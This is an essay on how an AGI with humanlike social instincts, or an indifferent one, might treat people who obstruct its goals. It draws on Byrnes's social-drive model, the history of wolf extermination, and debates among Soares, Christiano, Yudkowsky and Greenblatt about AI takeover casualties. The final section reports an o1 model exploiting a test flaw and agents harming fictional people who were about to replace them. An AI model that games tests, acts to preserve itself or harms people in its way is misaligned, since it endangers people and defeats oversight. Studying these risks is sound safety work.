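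Participants in these experiments decided alone and only once. A federal wolf hunter, by contrast, had a salary and a boss who counted scalps, and a settler in Tasmania had neighbors who wanted revenge. Employers and neighbors could make a reluctant person kill, or stop a willing one. A farmer who at first just wanted the wolf gone could also come to hate it after losing sheep for ten years.

The gap in power between an AGI and people is the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. Participants could hurt the stranger anonymously, so he couldn't take revenge, but they were still ordinary people imagining a single crime. A short online questionnaire can't show how it would affect a person's motives to spend years among creatures that could never threaten them.

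### An obstacle that can speak

Participants in the thumb experiment never heard from the victim, John, who could not beg to keep his thumb or offer money for it. Any prediction about people who can speak for themselves therefore goes beyond the data.

Pleading shows that a victim has a mind, so it should make an attacker who only wants some gain less willing to hurt him. The effect might be small, as it was for John, and the attacker would have a motive to see the victim as having less of a mind while he pleaded. Pleading would probably do less to stop an attacker who thinks the victim deserves to suffer, and it might even satisfy him by showing that the victim understood the punishment.

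Bargaining could work better against indifference than against a wish to punish, because it changes what the attacker gains. If John could pay more than $2 million to keep his thumb, a purely selfish attacker would take the money, however little he thought of John's mind. An attacker who wanted to punish him might refuse any price.

But people can also make enemies by speaking, which wolves can't. A person can threaten, lie, or agree to leave and then stay, and the stronger side may start to see him as guilty rather than just in the way. Recognizing his humanity would then protect him much less. Even so, talking ended the war in Tasmania in the same year that a newspaper there called for annihilation.

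## How humanlike social instincts might treat people who obstruct an AGI

The experiments on money and punishment can't show what happens in the brain when people decide whether to harm someone. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism, which he describes as a set of signals and their triggers. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out the hypothesis, and *Social drives 1* (2025) describes its everyday consequences.

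### Innate drives as a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI in which a program tries things and receives a number, called the reward, after each attempt. The reward can be positive or negative, and the rule that sets it is called the reward function. Over time the program comes to favor whatever tends to bring high rewards.

In Byrnes's rough model of how the brain learns, the cortex and several other areas start out knowing almost nothing and learn throughout life. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits specified by genes. Some of these circuits are innate drives, which together act as the brain's reward function. They produce a positive reward when a hungry person eats and a negative one when someone is in pain.

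A reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese usually causes one in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. After a reward, whatever the person was just thinking about starts to seem good for its own sake. Byrnes calls this a desire and thinks it lasts only as long as it keeps predicting rewards. On this account, a rancher who wants to kill wolves was born with simpler drives and acquired that desire through experience. An AGI with the same drives could have different experiences and develop desires that no human has had.

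Social drives are harder to explain than hunger because people learn concepts such as "neighbor" and "lawsuit" during their lives, so the genes can't contain a rule that refers to them. Byrnes suggests that the brain instead has built-in detectors for other humans, which turn on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person". Other parts of the brain learn which thoughts usually go with the signal, so it also comes on when someone thinks about a friend who is far away. Similarly, people who fear spiders get nervous when they hear that one is behind them.

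Byrnes thinks the brain stops attending to its own body while the signal is on. If the thought of a colleague then brings up the idea of stress, the brainstem can treat the stress as the colleague's. This takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require the person to imagine the colleague's point of view.

### The circuit for compassion and spite

The next step is to turn another person's apparent feelings into a reward. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, two things control this step. One is the friend-enemy parameter, a brain variable that is positive for people who seem to be on one's own side and negative for people one hates. The other is a brief jump in alertness, or arousal, which is larger when an encounter seems important, so a boss's mood usually matters more than a neighbor's even if both count as friends.

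Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram. A simple product gives the rough idea:

$$R = G \times F \times A \times P$$

Here $R$ is the reward. $G$ is 1 if the brain registers that it is thinking of a person and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the friend-enemy parameter, $A$ is arousal, which is never negative, and $P$ is how pleased the other person seems, which is negative if they seem distressed. When a friend is in pain, $F$ is positive and $P$ is negative, so the reward is negative and the observer feels bad. When an enemy is in pain, $F$ and $P$ are both negative, so the reward is positive and the observer enjoys it. If $G$, $F$ or $A$ is zero, the other person's pain doesn't affect the reward.

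The real circuit, if there is one, is surely messier. Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of neurons that suppress each other, so behavior may change sharply when one group takes over from the other.

He divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about the observer:

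| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: the observer wants the friend to be happy | Approval: the observer wants the friend to think well of him |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: the observer wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: the observer wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes argues that one circuit could produce both compassion and a desire for praise because people react most strongly to others at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about them. People therefore learn to want others to feel good about them in particular.

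### How much of this is guesswork

The circuit is a conjecture. Byrnes is confident about innate drives and built-in detectors, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative". He guesses that the friend and enemy neurons are in the middle part of the hypothalamus, but as far as he knows, nobody has identified them.

Animal research helps only a little. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites experiments in which rats freed other trapped rats, but only those they felt friendly toward. This fits the compassion half of the circuit, but Byrnes admits that a simpler mechanism could also explain it. For example, rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way about whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they hate.

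In the discussion below *Social drives 1*, a reader complained that Byrnes seemed to add parts to the model as he went along, and suggested some experiments. One would measure people's facial muscles while prompts switched their attention between a rival's good and bad points. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth doing, because he could easily explain either result. This is candid but also a serious weakness, since a theory that can explain either result doesn't predict one. He would rather have neuroscientists trace the connections from the brainstem's face detector. Until somebody does, the model is more useful for working out how an AGI might come to harm people than for estimating how likely that is.

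### Five ways for sympathy to fail

*Social drives 1* lists five ways a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering, and each corresponds to a term in the product.

The simplest way for sympathy to fail is for the observer not to think about the victim at all. The observer can also think about the victim without registering him as a person, perhaps by looking at his deformities instead of his face, or by regarding him as a kind of machine. In both cases $G$ is zero. If the observer sees the victim as an enemy, $F$ turns negative and the observer welcomes the suffering. If the victim seems unimportant, $A$ is small, which weakens sympathy without removing it. Finally, the observer may wrongly believe that the victim is fine, in which case sympathy works normally but uses a false value of $P$.

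These failures are sometimes motivated. A friend's suffering produces a negative reward, and the observer's brain learns to do whatever stops that negative reward. Helping the friend would work, but so would looking away, which is usually easier. Byrnes compares this to finding litter in a park. People may pick up a single piece, but if someone has emptied a dumpster on the grass, they are more likely to walk to another part. So a person who feels others' pain very strongly may be more tempted to shut it out.

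People can avoid the discomfort in any of the five ways, for example by finding reasons to think the victim deserves it or isn't really suffering. If the story of the rancher in the California cave is true, his switch to a revolver may have been another way of avoiding it.

Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to imagine themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, and that anxiety keeps returning their attention to things they would prefer to forget. Love and a general interest in other people probably help too. An AGI that had sympathy but lacked these other drives might find it easier than people do to look away from suffering.

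### How an obstacle becomes an enemy

In one of Byrnes's examples, Sally is drinking a box of juice, and someone who loves juice but has none finds it unpleasant to watch her. According to *Social drives 1*, when a person causes unpleasant feelings, the observer tends to see her less as a friend and more as an enemy, and starts looking for an excuse to blame her and pick a fight. In another example, two sisters want different dinners, and each makes the other less likely to get the evening she wants.

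Neither Sally nor the sisters have done anything wrong. If Byrnes is right, someone can become an enemy merely by being in the way. That would help explain why the farmer in the Ohio Valley talked of paying his wolves off in full, though they had only eaten sheep. But this part of the model is especially sketchy. Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail how the drift happens, and he calls himself "a bit hazy" on how the brain sets the friend-enemy parameter.

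An AGI with humanlike social instincts could harm someone who obstructs it in two ways. It could treat him as a pest, which requires only that its sympathy be absent or too weak to matter. Or it could treat him as an enemy, in which case its sympathy is reversed and it wants him to suffer. Byrnes thinks the wish to see someone suffer fades once satisfied, as hunger does after a meal, and that the winner of a bar fight usually doesn't go on kicking for hours. So an enemy might sometimes escape with only a beating, while someone clearing out pests has no reason to stop until they are gone.

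People can also switch between the two views, or back to sympathy. The reader who suggested the experiments asked why people feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes replied that the same man can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what people notice about him, and that this can change within a second or two. People partly control what they notice, and he thinks they tend to settle on whichever view feels better.

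### A town in the way

Suppose an AGI runs a company that wants to build a medical research center on land where 3,000 people live. The residents refuse to sell, and a court orders the company to stop. The AGI has the full set of human social instincts, including spite. This section is about what the AGI would want to do. Whether it would gain anything by attacking the town is a separate question that depends on possible losses and threats.

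If the AGI comes to see the residents as pests, it probably does so from a distance, knowing them through maps and court filings that contain no faces or voices to trigger its social instincts. It sees the lawsuit as a two-year delay, looks for ways to shorten it, and finds that the town would empty if its water became undrinkable. Now and then it thinks about a particular family and finds this unpleasant, so it learns to think about the construction schedule instead. Or it reads that most people who move to a new town settle in well, and decides not to look into what happens to the rest.

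After closer contact with the residents, the AGI might instead come to see them as enemies. Their lawyer accuses it of lying, protesters block its trucks, and every hearing delays the project again. The AGI now readily recognizes the residents as people with feelings, and it finds their distress rewarding. It might even refuse a settlement that would give it the land, because the money would please them.

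The AGI is most likely to sympathize with the residents if it sees them face to face, but if they are fighting the project at the time, it may come to see them as enemies instead.

Sympathy could still protect them. If the AGI sees them as friends and keeps them in mind, it will suffer when they do, and it can end its discomfort by building somewhere else. But this kind of sympathy responds to feelings, not to rights or consent. *Social drives 1* notes that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes, if such drugs worked well enough. An AGI might similarly move the residents by force to better houses and make sure they were happy there. It might also misjudge what they would mind. Byrnes warns that people often want others to be in situations they would like themselves, and an AGI that could easily move between computers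 might not see why anyone would object to moving house.

An AGI's sympathy for other people could also outweigh its sympathy for the residents. The research center might help thousands of patients, and an AGI could destroy the town out of compassion for them. Byrnes makes the general point that sympathy for one person can lead to harm for another.

The desire for approval would discourage the AGI from drugging the residents or moving them by force, because they would hate it for doing so. Byrnes thinks this desire is usually the stronger motive in people. He also thinks people imagine how they look to others, perhaps thousands of times a day, and feel pride or shame even when nobody is watching. An AGI with the same instinct might be ashamed to poison a water supply even if it was sure nobody would find out.

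But wanting approval could also turn the AGI against the town. Suppose the people it most admires are the company's executives, who want the center built. Byrnes thinks people sometimes get angry at rule-breakers because the anger shows their friends which side they are on. An AGI might likewise treat the protesters harshly to show the executives that it is on their side.

Nobody can say which of these motives would win, because the model gives no strengths for any of them.

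### Whether kindness depends on similarity

One reader objected to Byrnes that people are kind to other creatures roughly in proportion to how similar those creatures are to them. They care a lot about other humans, less about apes, still less about other mammals, billions of which they keep in factory farms, and almost not at all about microbes. If the human instinct is to be kind to creatures like oneself, an AGI with that instinct would be kind to other AGIs and might care as little about people as people do about microbes.

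Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't detect similarity. Dogs can be kind to humans and to goats, which don't look, sound or smell like dogs. He thinks people like elephants because of their faces and the way they move. Research suggests that the face detector in the human brainstem mostly responds to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. An AGI's designers could replace such a detector with an ordinary image classifier and train it to respond to whatever they chose. Byrnes thinks they could easily make an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

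This is a good answer to the claim that an AGI's kindness must go to its own kind, but it is less reassuring about how an AGI would treat people who obstruct it. Wolves have faces, as cows do, and look much like the dogs that many ranchers kept in the house. A face may be enough to start sympathy, but that sympathy didn't outweigh a rancher's interest in his calves. The AGI in the example may also rarely see a resident's face, so its sympathy would depend on how well it had learned to extend its reactions from faces to names in a court filing.

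A detector can also respond to things that have no welfare. People feel sorry for teddy bears, and Byrnes considers it a serious problem if an AGI spends resources looking after such things. Designers would have to make the detector broad enough to include every human, however unusual, and narrow enough to exclude dolls and photographs.

Editing the detector works only if the designers build it themselves. They could instead let many AGIs live together in a simulated world until they developed social instincts. Byrnes said he had no idea whether such AGIs would treat humans as members of their own group, as outsiders, or as things to which social instincts don't apply. The researcher he was debating thought they would recognize people if the simulation contained realistic humans. They might, but they could recognize people without counting them as friends.

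### Approval from people who don't matter

The desire for approval restrains people only if they care what the other person thinks. Byrnes remarks that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes his nine-year-old, who craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

Byrnes once thought people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks this desire depends more on how much seems to be at stake in dealing with the person, which is the arousal term $A$. People care somewhat about a tall stranger's approval because he could win a fight, and employees care about a boss's because she can change their lives. The more powerful an AGI becomes, the less the town's residents can do to affect it, and the less their opinion may matter to it. Since the same term multiplies sympathy, their suffering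 would matter less too.

A court that could shut the AGI down would keep the stakes high, but then the AGI would be responding to the court's power over it.

Byrnes presents his doubts about a machine that nobody could catch as a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist says that the desire for approval works among people of similar power, who can shame one another. The optimist replies that people also live up to the standards of audiences that can't reward or punish them, including cartoon characters. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive a huge gap in power, but wouldn't do so automatically.

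Much would then depend on what the AGI took pride in. Byrnes writes that someone can become a proud wine expert by picking up an interest in wine from people they admire, or by loving wine first and then coming to admire others who love it. He prefers the second way for an AGI, because an AGI that starts from other people's approval may learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest. He would give it a strong dislike of being confused, hoping this would grow into pride in finding and telling the truth.

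That might stop the AGI from deceiving the court, but not from truthfully telling the residents that it was about to destroy their homes. Byrnes's favorite plan partly avoids the problem, because the AGI would study what to do about dangerous AI and explain the options to people instead of acting on its own. He expects even that plan to fail, though he thinks the others are worse. One danger he sees is that an AGI that cared too much about the future would escape and act on its own.

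### Weakening spite and strengthening compassion

Byrnes's plan to leave out schadenfreude and picking fights depends on separating the drives behind them from the drive behind compassion. He thinks this is possible, and that designers could also make compassion stronger than it is in any human. The simplest way to remove spite would be to keep the friend-enemy parameter positive. He isn't worried that such an AGI would be too gentle to deal with bullies, because it could stop them out of sympathy for their victims.

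But an AGI that couldn't see the residents as enemies could still avoid the discomfort of their distress in the four other ways. Stronger compassion might even make it more likely to do so, since looking at the victims would be more painful. A designer who strengthened compassion would probably also need a way to keep the AGI's attention on the people it was hurting.

Removing an emotion could have other side effects. In Byrnes's model, the brain uses what it has learned from its own feelings to work out what others feel. An AGI that had never been angry might therefore fail to recognize anger in the residents. He has considered leaving in a little spite, or including it only during training, and he hopes engineers might find another way around the problem. He has also worried that adult social emotions might develop together, so that removing a bad one would damage the rest.

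Too much sympathy is dangerous in a different way. Byrnes thinks that sympathy with nothing to balance it would lead an AGI to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table and giving them heroin. A very small amount of sympathy would have no effect. He reasons that there must be a useful range somewhere between these extremes, but he doesn't know where.

Even if designers found the right settings, companies might not keep them. Byrnes expects competition to favor selfish and ruthless AGIs over generous ones. A company whose AGI gave up the site when the residents objected could lose business to a rival whose AGI didn't. He also worries that some researchers will leave out the social instincts just to see what happens. But he finds that many people like the idea of a humanlike AGI, including some who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their support could help get such an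 AGI built, but it wouldn't make a generous one profitable.

### An AGI outside the human range

Byrnes distinguishes two arguments that an AGI with social instincts would be safe. The first assumes that the AGI would resemble humans in every respect, so people could judge its safety by looking at how humans behave. The second allows for differences, but its designers would need to understand exactly how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behavior. He calls the second argument much harder, and he thinks designers will need that one.

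An AGI would lack a human upbringing and would probably have only part of the human circuitry. Its designers may hope that a fifth of that circuitry accounts for most of human social behavior. They could also give the AGI ten times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has room for. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and kindness in humans. Even if there were one, he would hesitate to extend it to a mind so far outside the normal human range.

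Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would weaken all four social rewards but leave drives such as hunger at full strength. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a small error in copying human social instincts, such as one badly set number, could produce an AGI that pursued its projects as energetically as any human but cared about nobody.

Designers also could not rely on a good upbringing to correct the error. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving homes have later maimed people. Byrnes thinks that childhood matters, but that an AGI that kept learning would gradually settle into whatever behavior suited its drives and environment.

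The less an AGI resembles a human, the less we can infer about it from how humans treated wolves or one another. This weakens the reassuring parts of that history as evidence more than the alarming parts. The people who brought wolves back to Yellowstone had to care somewhat about wolves, and an AGI with badly copied instincts might not care about people. It could still clear a town out of its way, because doing so doesn't require social instincts.

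## Whether a much stronger AGI would gain by removing people

An AGI might gain by getting rid of people in its way even if it felt nothing about them. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a well-known illustration when he answered questions on Reddit in October 2015. In the version printed in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015), he said that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but drowns them by flooding a valley with an anthill in it.

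In Hawking's analogy, the ants die as a side effect of building the dam. They don't delay it, and the engineer would gain nothing by killing ants on higher ground. The analogy leaves out obstruction, but people could delay an AGI's projects in many ways. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer mentions another difference in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Humans and ants both evolved, whereas people would have made the AI, so it might have feelings about people, good or bad, that people never had about ants.

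### Energy, sunlight and a second superintelligence

Soares gives two kinds of reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. One concerns resources. Plants, animals and people contain energy that an AI could use to think faster or launch spacecraft sooner. Soares recalls that burning a square meter of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hasn't checked the figure in years. The sun has vastly more energy, but an AI with no reason to spare life would take both, provided the living world yielded more energy than the AI used to collect it. Surrounding the sun with solar collectors would also freeze the Earth, even if the AI never touched anyone.

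These people would die partly because the AI had a use for them and partly as a side effect. Soares's other reason is that people could get in the way. Those who had just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone.

An AI that tolerated people would risk more than a rancher who tolerated wolves and lost some calves, because people might build a rival that took everything from it. But people need computers to build a superintelligence, so an AI might prefer to seize the computers and chip factories, which are easier to find than eight billion people. The ethicists who discussed malaria similarly preferred attacking the parasite to wiping out the mosquitoes. A reader of Soares's post also argued that several superintelligent AI police for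 each person would use little energy compared with a human body. Soares's argument is more convincing for the first months after an AI takes power, when it might have few guards and little control over factories.

Soares says that an AI that cared about people and enjoyed having them around wouldn't kill them, but that nobody knows how to make one. Byrnes's proposal is an attempt to make one, so Soares's argument about an indifferent AI can't show that a humanlike AGI would kill people. His argument describes what might happen if the designers failed, or if the AGI's sympathy worked but didn't extend to humans.

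### One part in a billion

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied below the post that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He thought sparing them would mainly delay the AI, because building factories as fast as possible would ruin the climate. Keeping the Earth livable might slow it down by about a month. That delay would matter little to an AI that expected to use the resources of other stars for billions of years.

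A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would happily spend more than that to protect the environment, for example, or to avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about. An AI with even a trace of similar concern for people would give up that small a share of its resources to let them live.

If an AGI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, a slight wish for them to die could also be enough to make it kill them. Christiano accepts this. It is a reason to worry about an AGI with the full set of human instincts, because its friend-enemy parameter might turn negative toward people who had opposed it.

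Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), a longtime colleague of Soares, argues against a cruder version of the argument that sparing people would take few resources. In this version, the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the Earth blocks about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that isn't a reason for him to do it.

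Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree on how much an AGI would give up by sparing people. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on anything "if he wanted to", and that whether an AGI spares people likewise depends almost entirely on whether it wants to. Christiano thinks that minds tend to have messy, varied preferences, so an AI would probably want people to survive at least a little. Soares and Yudkowsky respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that most slightly humanlike preferences would not give people even a slightly nice future. Soares expects that an AI which cared a little about something like humans would replace them with a version it liked better. He compares it to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so end up changing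 nature a great deal.

This objection is stronger if the AGI's designers copied human compassion with slight errors than if they copied it successfully, since people don't usually want to replace their friends with improved versions.

A slight preference can also go unserved because nobody gets around to acting on it. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that people and organizations are bad at looking after tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Hawking's engineer might gladly give a dollar to save the ants, but somebody would have to find the anthill, work out how to move it and spend a morning doing so. Greenblatt thinks AIs might be better than people at looking after such priorities.

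### Who pays for tolerance

Ranchers had a similar choice between paying for tolerance and paying for removal. Suppose a nuisance costs someone $c$, removing it would cost $k$, and the person's total means are $M$. Let $v$ be the share of those means that the person would give up to let the victims live. Removal is worthwhile if

$$\frac{c}{M} > \frac{k}{M} + v.$$

For someone indifferent to the victims, $v$ is zero. It is negative for someone who wants them to suffer, who may therefore pay to remove them even if they cost him nothing. The left side, the cost of tolerance as a share of one's means, varies enormously:

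| Who tolerates the nuisance | What it costs | Share of means |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary rancher with 300 calves | Wolves kill six calves a year | 2 percent of the calves |
| Cattle owners in western Montana, taken together | Confirmed wolf kills in 2012 | About 0.015 percent of the cattle |
| A patient AGI with no rivals | Christiano's upper estimate | 0.0000001 percent |
| The same AGI, if it valued each later year 5 percent less | A month's delay | About 0.4 percent |
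| An AGI racing against a rival | Possible defeat | Up to 100 percent |

Western Montana's cattle owners as a group lose a small share to wolves, though it is about 150,000 times as large as Christiano's upper estimate. But a few ranchers may bear most of the loss, and for them it can easily exceed the price of poison. A driver in the city may care a little about wolves and lose nothing to them. When taxpayers compensate a rancher, they spread a large individual loss across many people, so each pays very little.

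A single AGI in control of everything would bear the whole burden of tolerating people, but it would have far more resources than any rancher. If Christiano's estimate is right, it would spare people even if it cared about them thousands of times less than most people care about wolves. In this case, the comparison with ranching suggests that the AGI would tolerate people, because ranchers had much more to gain from killing wolves than it would from killing people.

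The comparison reverses if the AGI is impatient. Christiano treats a month's delay as trivial because the AGI would have billions of years ahead of it. But people usually prefer a benefit this year to the same benefit next year, and an AGI with humanlike drives might too. At a modest discount rate of 5 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped for by about 0.4 percent, roughly four million times the loss in Christiano's upper estimate. Copying human drives could therefore make an AGI willing to give up more for people's survival, but also increase how much it would have to give up.

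Greenblatt also lists impatience as one reason slight concern might not be enough. But he adds that an impatient AI would be more willing to accept a deal and less interested in taking over, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won.

An AGI may also want something narrower than to fill the universe with what it values. The AGI that wanted to build a medical research center on the site of a town would lose two years to the residents' lawsuit. That delay is negligible on a cosmic scale, but it would be a serious loss to a company with one project and a budget. If the AGI cared mainly about that project, as a rancher cares mainly about his ranch, the town would be a large obstacle.

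### Rivals and weak AIs

Although Christiano thinks a secure AI could spare people if it cared about them even slightly, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AIs. An AI that develops a few days faster than its rivals may get a much larger share of the available resources, even though the total hardly changes. An AI that slowed down to protect people could therefore lose the war and fail to protect them.

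Ranchers can face a milder version of this. A rancher who pays for guards and fences while his competitors poison wolves may go out of business, even if they would all prefer to keep some wolves. A law that binds all of them solves the problem, and an agreement among AIs might do the same if they could enforce it.

Christiano also worries about AIs that are too weak to feel safe. Such an AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threat, or it might be unable to ensure that people were harmless without killing them. A much stronger AI could safely ignore the same people.

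The danger from obstruction is probably greatest when an AGI is strong enough to defeat people but not strong enough to ignore them. Tasmania's colonists were in roughly that position in 1830, when they could win the war but still lost huts and sheep every week. An AGI could therefore kill a great many people before it became secure, even if it would be humane afterward.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would shorten the dangerous period, but it would also leave people dependent on one AI's preferences, which Soares doubts would include keeping people alive.

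Combining the various risks, Greenblatt estimates that if AIs that defied their developers' intentions took over, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. Much of this risk comes from industrial growth, which he expects to kill about 30 percent of people on average, with a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because other powerful beings would reward them for it.

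If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, but with only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The takeover deaths would mostly be due to obstruction, with AIs killing people to win or keep power. Obstruction would plausibly kill many people but seldom all of them, because a few scattered survivors would no longer be much of a threat. Ranchers had more reason to kill every wolf, since even one surviving pair could eventually kill a rancher's calves.

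Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and all these numbers are guesses. One reader who followed the same steps put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make the outlook far worse. The estimates also cover any kind of AI that takes over against its makers' wishes, so they are weak evidence of how a humanlike AGI would behave.

### What people could offer, and what they could threaten

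*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, whereas an AI could talk to people. The paper is responding to a common objection to the idea that a powerful AI might trade with people, which is that people don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or looking for leaks behind walls. Grace estimates that a million ants could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't tell them what they want or promise to pay them.

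One service on Grace's list is getting out of the way, which even creatures with no skills can offer. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the kitchen and poison for staying, both sides would gain from a deal. Similarly, the people of a town could agree to move, or the AGI could agree to build around them.

But the AGI has no reason to give people more for leaving than it would lose by removing them by force. If force takes little effort, people can't get much for leaving, and the offer may resemble the one that Tasmania's government made to the last fighters in the east. Some people would refuse any such offer. One participant in an online discussion of Grace's argument guessed that between 0.1 and 20 percent of people, depending on the population, would take "leave or die" as an insult and sabotage whoever made the offer. He said he wouldn't make a deal with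 ants if he expected even 1 percent of them to react like that. His objection matters less if the AGI can deal with saboteurs one by one, as governments do with criminals.

Grace concedes that AI might eventually do everything people can do. She adds that AI could become very powerful before then, so people might keep some useful jobs for a while. Economists have a more general argument for trade, called comparative advantage, that two parties can both gain from trading even if one is better at everything.

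Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia makes both faster than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make what it wants and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Yudkowsky objects that this calculation assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work often wasn't worth the hay they ate. Native Americans' labor, he says, wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land was. Wolfe gives a similar explanation of why settlers eliminated people instead of employing them. People need food, water and sunlight, and an AGI with a more profitable use for these would gain nothing from the trade. So usefulness would protect people best in the early years,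 while machines were still scarce or expensive.

One essayist takes a more hopeful view, based on how species deal with each other in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees, which pollinate crops, even though bees sting. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore most plankton. He concludes that extermination is rare and that an AGI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. He argues that greater power would make it easier for an AGI to kill people but also to cooperate with them or avoid them, so power alone doesn't make extermination more likely.

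The last point is sound, but counting species is a poor way to estimate the odds, because many species, including most plankton, have never been in people's way. Animals that people did see as obstacles are a better comparison, and they have fared much worse. A survey of how people get along with living species also leaves out the thylacine and every other animal that people drove to extinction. And being ignored doesn't protect an animal that lives in a valley people are about to flood with a dam, as the essayist acknowledges about rainforest animals.

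People could also make deals with an AGI. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, recommends training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that make contracts between people and AIs credible. A risk-averse AGI would presumably prefer steady pay to a gamble on seizing power. An AGI that couldn't trust people might attack before they could switch it off, so seeing them keep a contract could remove one motive for killing them.

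These contracts need somebody who can enforce them. Once an AGI is much stronger than every court and army, it can break a promise and lose little, unless other powerful AIs would punish it or it wants to think of itself as trustworthy. People would do better to make such agreements early, and to design them so that the AGI still gains by keeping them after it has become strong.

People's ability to resist makes removing them harder, which favors a bargain, but it also makes leaving them alone more dangerous. Aboriginal attacks in Tasmania had both effects on the colonists. A credible promise not to build a rival AI would help people more than a threat, because it would make them less dangerous to tolerate and wouldn't make them look like enemies. But billions of people can't easily make that promise together, and the AGI might need to watch them anyway.

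### What current AI agents show

Today's AI agents are mostly language models that developers have set up to carry out tasks on computers. Some are very persistent in getting around obstacles. Yudkowsky describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program, but the program failed to start. The model got the answer anyway by exploiting a flaw in the test system. Yudkowsky thinks training an AI on hard problems tends to make it this tenacious. However, no person was in the model's way, so the test didn't measure how it would treat someone who was.

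In tests in 2025, AI agents from several companies sometimes took harmful action against fictional people who were about to replace them or whose plans conflicted with the agents' goals. In incidents in 2026, agents went past limits people had set for them.

These tests are weak evidence about a brain-like AGI. A language model learns first by predicting what people write, including stories in which a cornered machine or employee fights back, so it may be repeating a familiar plot. For the same reason, kind words from a language model are weak evidence that it cares about anyone. The AGI that Byrnes has in mind would learn mainly from its own rewards, and its treatment of people would depend on innate drives that no language model has. The agents in these tests were also not much stronger than the people around them, and researchers often designed the situations to leave them few good options.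 But the tests do suggest that an AI can act against people who block its goals even if nobody gave it a drive for spite.
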